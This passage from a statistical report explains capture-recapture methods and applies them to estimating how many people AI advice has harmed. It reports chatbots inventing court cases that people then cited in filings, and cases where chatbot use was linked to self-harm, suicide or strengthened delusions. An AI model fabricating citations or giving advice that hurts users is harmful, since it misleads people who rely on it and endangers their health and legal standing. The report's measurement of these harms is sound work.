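Sometimes there is only one set of records, but some people appear in it more than once. Suppose doctors, relatives and pharmacists had reported 48 of the 150 people harmed, 40 of them once and 8 twice. Anne Chao, a Taiwanese statistician, showed in the 1980s how to turn these repeat counts into a lower bound:

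unreported ≥ once² / (2 × twice) = 40² / (2 × 8) = 100.

Together with the 48 people reported, this gives at least 148 people harmed.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen. If each person receives an average of *m* reports, the shares of people with none, one and two are e^(−*m*), *m*e^(−*m*) and *m*²e^(−*m*)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some people are more likely than others to be reported, the number with no reports is larger than the formula gives, so the formula is still a valid lower bound even though these differences make the two-list estimate unreliable.

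The formula may give more than the true number, and so fail as a lower bound, if too few people appear to have two reports. This can happen when relatives stop reporting once they know that a doctor has done so, or when the investigator fails to match two reports about the same person. If the investigator missed two of the eight matches, there would seem to be 44 people with one report and 6 with two, and the formula would give 161. Copied reports make the result too low, so the bound is less informative but still valid.

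The bound also has chance error, because it depends on only 8 people. A cautious investigator would use the lower end of its 95% interval, which is about 40 unreported people. The formula is meant for records in which a person can appear many times. For the original pair of lists, where 54 people appear once and 8 twice, it would give 182 unlisted people, about double the true number.

### How well the method has worked

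Statisticians have argued about capture-recapture for almost two centuries. Adolphe Quetelet promoted it as an efficient way to count populations, but abandoned it in the 1820s after a critic questioned its assumptions. In 1999 the statistician R. M. Cormack wrote that many medical studies gave "estimates which are not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal defended the method and published recommendations for using it.

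Researchers have used capture-recapture to count injuries caused by medicines, the established use closest to counting harm from advice. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* combined the administrative records of a hospital in Angers, France, with the national database of suspected side effects. The study checked conditions like those above before using Chapman's formula. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, another French study of drug-induced kidney injuries, researchers found 75% of the cases by following a group of patients, while the national database contained 6.1%.

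The 75% makes this kind of estimate fairly robust. If the two percentages are shares of the estimated total, and *k* was really 2 instead of 1, the true total would be about 23% higher than the estimate. The original lists in the invented case contain only 62 of 150 people, so the same dependence would mean a total of 238, or 59% more. The more cases the lists miss, the more the result depends on the assumption about *k*.

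The French results still depend on whether doctors who notice a kidney injury in hospital are also more likely to report it. If they are, the true total is higher than estimated and both percentages are too high. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* cites a recommendation to use at least three sources for this reason.

The best way to check the method is to use it on a population of known size. Hook and Regal devised a way to do this with ordinary lists, which Binette and Steorts applied to data on modern slavery. In the UK data, for example, local authorities had listed 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. Binette and Steorts hid the other 54 and tried to estimate the 94 from the overlaps among those 40. They repeated this with 11 lists from three countries:

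| Method | Typical estimate, as a share of the true number | 95% intervals that contained the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model with selected pairs | 84% | 90% |
| All lists assumed independent | 75% | 88% |
| Average over many models of list dependence | 71% | 80% |
| Hidden groups | 59% | 60% |

The typical estimates leave out one list that had no overlap data. All the methods tended to underestimate, and the simplest did about as well as the more elaborate ones. Binette and Steorts call the results highly encouraging, but that seems too favourable given that the intervals missed the true number between 10% and 40% of the time. They acknowledge that the test may be too easy, because everyone in it was known to at least one organisation, while the people an investigator most wants to count may be unlike anyone on a list. In a separate calculation where lists missed about three-quarters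 of the population, fairly modest differences in people's chances of being listed reduced the estimates to about half the true total, and using six lists instead of three hardly helped.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

Silverman's report on modern slavery in the UK is probably the best-known recent use of the method. The police, charities, local authorities, government agencies and the public had identified 2,744 potential victims in 2013, of whom 221 were on more than one list. Silverman estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims in total, and the government used this estimate in preparing the Modern Slavery Act 2015. He called the findings tentative because the assumptions were plausible but difficult to verify.

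Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected to how Silverman chose his model. Five lists form ten pairs. Silverman added pairs one at a time and kept the six that made a clear difference, then calculated the interval as if the other four were known to be unnecessary. Including all ten hardly changed the estimate, but it widened the interval from about 9,900–13,100 to about 6,200–20,800. Whitehead and colleagues also simulated 10,000 data sets with a known answer. Intervals calculated Silverman's way contained the correct answer only 39.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% when the model included every pair.

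Their other objection was that Silverman had set all the triple terms to zero without justification. When they started with every pair and triple term and removed the less useful ones, an equally standard procedure, they got an estimate of 5,552, about half of his. They found no good reason to prefer either result. They recommended abandoning the method for this purpose and instead tracking the number of identified victims, allowing for known changes in detection.

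Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). This account of their arguments comes from their critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020). Vincent and colleagues regarded the method as widely accepted and thought the simulations should have assumed that the four omitted pairs really were unnecessary. They also suggested that the criticism would disqualify "the entire field of statistical modelling". Whitehead and colleagues replied that a method should work whatever the truth is, and that most statistical models don't have to estimate the size of a population that is mostly missing.

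The defenders have a better case on the first objection than on the second. A newer technique repeats the choice of model on many resampled versions of the data, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in that choice. For the UK data it gives 9,300 to 14,300, only moderately wider than the original. But Binette and Steorts found that small changes to the data could widen this kind of interval to between about 4 and 12 times the number of identified victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000. No resampling technique can show whether the triple terms are zero. Silverman later acknowledged, in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), that a small proportion of possible models gave rather different answers. He proposed a new approach that was stable on the examples he tried.

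Official bodies have also disagreed. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method, partly because of problems with the model and changes in the data. Its *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) stated that there was no suitable method for accurately counting victims. Yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime published a manual on using capture-recapture for human trafficking, *Monitoring human trafficking prevalence through multiple system estimation* (2022). A review for the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), called capture-recapture the most cost-efficient and least biased method available for modern slavery as a whole. The review came from the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman was based when he wrote his 2019 paper.

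The interval of 10,000 to 13,000 may be inaccurate even if the review is right that the alternatives are worse. Other UK estimates range from 8,300 to 136,000, partly because they define slavery differently. The evidence supports the conclusion that the lists missed thousands of potential victims, but it doesn't establish whether the total was nearer 5,000 or 20,000. Repeating the estimate with current records would be difficult because the Home Office merges referrals of the same person from different organisations into one record, which removes the overlap that the method needs.

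### Counting deaths in Kosovo

Researchers have used the same method to estimate deaths in several wars, including those in Guatemala, Peru and Kosovo. For Kosovo in the spring of 1999, they had four lists containing 4,400 civilian deaths. Three of the lists came from separate interviews with refugees and one from exhumations.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues analysed these lists under two identifying assumptions. Setting the highest term to zero gave 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. They thought it more plausible that two of the interview lists, made by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent. Both organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither had tried to include or exclude people who had spoken to the other. These lists contained 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 on both, so the two-list formula gives

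(1,528 × 685) / 108 ≈ 9,691,

with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308.

The two lists may not have been fully independent. Human Rights Watch used reports of abuses to help choose where to interview, so deaths in the worst-hit areas may have been more likely to appear on both. With a *k* of 1.1, the estimate rises to 10,534, and with a *k* of 1.4, to 12,942. The estimate would reach 16,941 only if *k* were almost 2.

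Two other studies, using different data, had estimated 12,000 deaths (interval 5,500 to 18,300) and 8,000 deaths (5,800 to 10,200). Both intervals include 9,691, but only the first includes 16,941, so these studies favour the lower estimate. Without them, an analyst would have to choose between 9,691 and 16,941 by judging how the organisations had found their witnesses.

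## Which lists of AI harm could be compared

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many people AI advice has harmed. The nearest attempt is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from all of their logs.

Several kinds of lists include people harmed by AI advice, but it is hard to find two that don't copy from each other and whose entries an investigator can match.

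| List | Who gets onto it | Can outsiders match cases without names? | Lists it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-fed incident databases | People whose story reached a journalist | Often, from details in the articles | Other databases and compilations |
| Clinical case reports | Patients whose doctors learned about the chatbot and wrote up the case | Yes, if the illness is rare | News, incident databases |
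| Poison-centre and hospital records | People who sought care, if staff recorded the chatbot's role | Rarely, because common injuries look alike | Case reports, regulators' files |
| Lawsuits | People with serious harm, evidence and a lawyer | Most lawsuits give names | News, incident databases |
| Regulators' complaint files | People who know where to complain | Rarely, if the regulator removes personal details | News |
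| Support-group registers | People who blame a chatbot and look for help | Sometimes, if the story is detailed | News, research, lawsuits |
| Providers' own records | Users who complain or whose chats a filter flags | No, because companies keep these records private | Regulators' files, where the law requires reports |

Lawsuits and incident databases are closely connected. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* page includes the suicides of a 16-year-old and of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and both entries describe lawsuits by the parents against OpenAI. Lawsuits and this database would overlap heavily, partly because journalists cover lawsuits and the database collects their articles, so an estimate based on comparing the two would be too low. The connection may become stronger, because the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, according to its *Overview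 and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

Case reports can also end up in the databases. The AI Incident Database has an entry, with five reports attached, for the man who replaced salt with bromide. The entry doesn't name him, but his age, sex and rare illness are enough to match it to his doctors' paper. A record of a 72-year-old woman who fell in March, however, could match hundreds of people.

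Some lists that look separate come from the same news stories. For Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a psychiatrist and a student searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism for harm from chatbots. Comparing their cases with those in an incident database would largely mean comparing two sets of news reports. Richards and colleagues note that a third database, AIAAIC, also relies mainly on news and trade media.

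The Human Line Project, a support organisation, publishes stories that people submit or that have already appeared in the media. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of it or of the AI Incident Database, so they won't report to either.

Health records depend much less on the news. Reiter describes a Danish study that searched psychiatric notes from between September 2022 and June 2025 and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by strengthening delusions. But staff can only record chatbot use they know about, so real poison-centre and hospital records would probably be much less complete than the lists in the previous section's example.

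The most promising existing pair is probably health records and an AI provider's complaint file, because neither relies on journalists. Someone with legal access to both could match them by name or email address, but the lists would not be fully independent, since badly hurt people are more likely both to see a doctor and to complain. Companies' published financial reports can't replace the complaint file, because *Whose Risks Count?* was able to match incidents to them only by type of risk, not case by case.

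### Six cases in one database and three in another

Mengesha and colleagues searched two incident databases for cases linking chatbots to self-harm in 2025. After setting aside safety tests and general stories, they had six individual cases from the AI Incident Database and three from the OECD monitor. They don't identify the cases, so nobody can tell from their paper how many were on both lists. The 16-year-old's death is dated April 2025 and received wide coverage, so the overlap is probably at least 1. Chapman's formula gives these estimates:

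| Cases on both lists | Different cases on the two lists together | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 7 | about 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

Adding or removing a single match changes the result greatly. With an overlap of 3, every case on the shorter list is also on the longer one, so the formula for the 95% interval gives a margin of zero, and six cases would seem to be the exact total.

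The lists also use different definitions. The six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as suicide and self-harm, while the three cases are described as suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. An investigator would have to remove any case that only one of the databases could have counted.

Even with a common definition, each of the three totals would estimate only the number of newsworthy cases. Suppose journalists hear about 12 of the 150 people harmed in the invented case. Two databases each list 6 of the 12, and 3 people are on both. The two-list formula gives 6 × 6 / 3 = 12, which is the number of people journalists heard about. The other 138 had no chance of getting onto either list, so the overlap provides no information about them.

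The estimate could be too low even for newsworthy cases. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably share many sources, and a death that dozens of newspapers cover is likely to appear in both. The total of 6 to 13 therefore can't be used to check the paper's other estimate, of about 4 million conversations with a poor response.

### Court filings with invented citations

Invented legal citations suit the method much better. Chatbots sometimes make up court cases, and some people cite them in court filings. These filings are dated and often public. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists without seeing the chat, and the filing shows that someone acted on the chatbot's answer. The consequences can include fines and dismissed claims.

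Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

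The database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases overall. Both conclusions may be right, but the list can't establish either, because judges may also be mentioning invented citations less often now that such citations are familiar, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

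The best existing US lists to compare with Charlotin's come from Lexis and Westlaw, two legal research services that put warnings on decisions discussing invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw had warnings on 797. It doesn't report how many cases the lists share, but an investigator could find out by matching court, case name and date. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded Charlotin's full database in October, so matching would not require special access.

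If 800 of the 889 Lexis decisions were also in Charlotin's database, the two-list formula would give

(1,058 × 889) / 800 ≈ 1,176 decisions.

This would estimate how many written decisions discuss invented citations, but not how many filings contain them. All three lists leave out filings where nobody noticed the invented citations or the judge didn't mention them.

The lists may also take cases from one another. Charlotin credits other trackers for some entries. The UNC librarian had set up an alert for the wording of Westlaw's warning, and a list built that way copies Westlaw's. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, a total that combines their own findings with those of other trackers. To use it as a second list, an investigator would have to separate out the cases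 that the three researchers found themselves.

In other countries, the possible second lists are smaller. Law360 Canada describes a keyword search that found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that flagged non-existent cases. Charlotin's Canadian entries for the same dates would be a natural comparison, but in 29 of the 111 decisions the court did not conclusively establish where the false citations came from.

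The British lists need more preparation before they can be compared. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed cases, and some of its 100 entries may concern the same judgment. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, which is a different problem from an invented citation.

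Courts could create two better lists. Opposing lawyers often point out invented citations and judges sometimes find them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. If court staff checked each filing before reading the other side's response, researchers could use the overlap between what the staff and the opposing lawyers found to estimate how many invented citations both had missed. The estimate would be too low if some inventions were so plausible that both groups tended to overlook them.

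A random sample of filings would avoid this problem if the checking were thorough. Charlotin's automated citation checker found at least two apparently invented citations in a brief from a Kansas case, although the court had not determined whether the brief contained any. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project that check citations against court records. A person would still have to review each citation the tools couldn't match, because a typing error can make a real case look invented.

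Suppose a court system receives a million briefs in a year. An investigator checks 20,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds invented citations in 100. That implies about 5,000 in the whole year, give or take 1,000. If 10 of the 100 are also in Charlotin's database, the database contains roughly a tenth of the cases. (These figures are invented.)

The same check would miss bad legal advice that cites real cases, such as an argument that damages the client's position. It also counts filings rather than people.

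### Making one list a random sample

Random selection removes most of the dependence between lists. If a computer picks one emergency patient in five for an interview, a patient on the poison centre's list has the same chance of selection as any other emergency patient, however badly hurt they are.

In the invented case, suppose all 150 people harmed go to an emergency department. In an earlier section, 40,150 people on the medicine had a serious fall during the 60 days, so interviewing one in five of them would take about 8,000 interviews. On average, the sample would include 30 of the 150 people harmed, and 6 of those would also be among the 30 people on the poison centre's list. The two-list formula then gives 30 × 30 / 6 = 150.

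The investigator can do better by using the sampling fraction, which is known exactly because the investigator chose it:

total = people on the existing list + unlisted people in the sample / sampling fraction
= 30 + 24 / 0.2 = 150.

This estimate of 150 people has a margin of about 43 either way, compared with about 74 for the usual interval based on the overlap. Dividing 30 by 0.2, without using the poison centre's list, also gives 150, with a margin of 48, so that list adds little to the estimate of the total. Comparing the lists is useful mainly because it shows that the poison centre recorded about a fifth of the cases, a fraction that might help with a similar error later.

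The interviews would also include about 6 people who had taken the wrong dose but would have fallen anyway, and the investigator would have to subtract them.

A survey of harm from AI advice in general would need to cover all emergency patients, not just those on one medicine. Its size depends on how common such harm is:

| Share of emergency patients harmed by AI advice | Interviews for a margin of 50% | Interviews for a margin of 20% |
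|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In the Danish study, staff had recorded harm from chatbots in fewer than 1 in 1,000 psychiatric patients. If the share in emergency departments were similar, even a rough estimate would take 15,000 interviews or more. The true share could be higher, because the Danish staff were not asking every patient about chatbots, or lower, because psychiatric patients are not typical. A pilot study of a few thousand patients would help settle this before anyone paid for a full survey. A survey of only a few hospitals would need more interviews, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another.

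Most interviews could stop after the first of these questions:

- Before you came here, where did you look for information or advice about this problem or your medicines? (The choices would include a leaflet, a pharmacist, a relative, a website and a chatbot.)
- What did you ask the chatbot, when did you ask, and what did it answer? Can you show us the conversation?
- What did you do next, and what would you have done without the answer?
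- Have you told a poison centre, the company, a regulator, a lawyer, a support group or a journalist?
- May we use your name and date of birth to look for you on their lists?

The last question solves the matching problem for patients who agree, if the other organisations kept names and may share them. Reviewers would then judge whether the advice was wrong and whether it probably led to the visit. They should not know which patients were on another list, because knowing this could make them more willing to blame the chatbot.

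People selected at random may still not answer honestly. Suppose everyone on the poison centre's list talks openly about the chatbot, but half of the other people harmed are too embarrassed to mention it. The sample would then find 6 listed and 12 unlisted people, and both formulas would give 90 instead of 150. As in the surveys described earlier, relatives should be able to answer for patients who are too ill.

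The estimate covers only people who reach an emergency department. It leaves out anyone who died at home, and anyone whose loss was financial or legal. Estimating those harms requires random samples from other sources, such as court filings or the clients of a debt advice charity.
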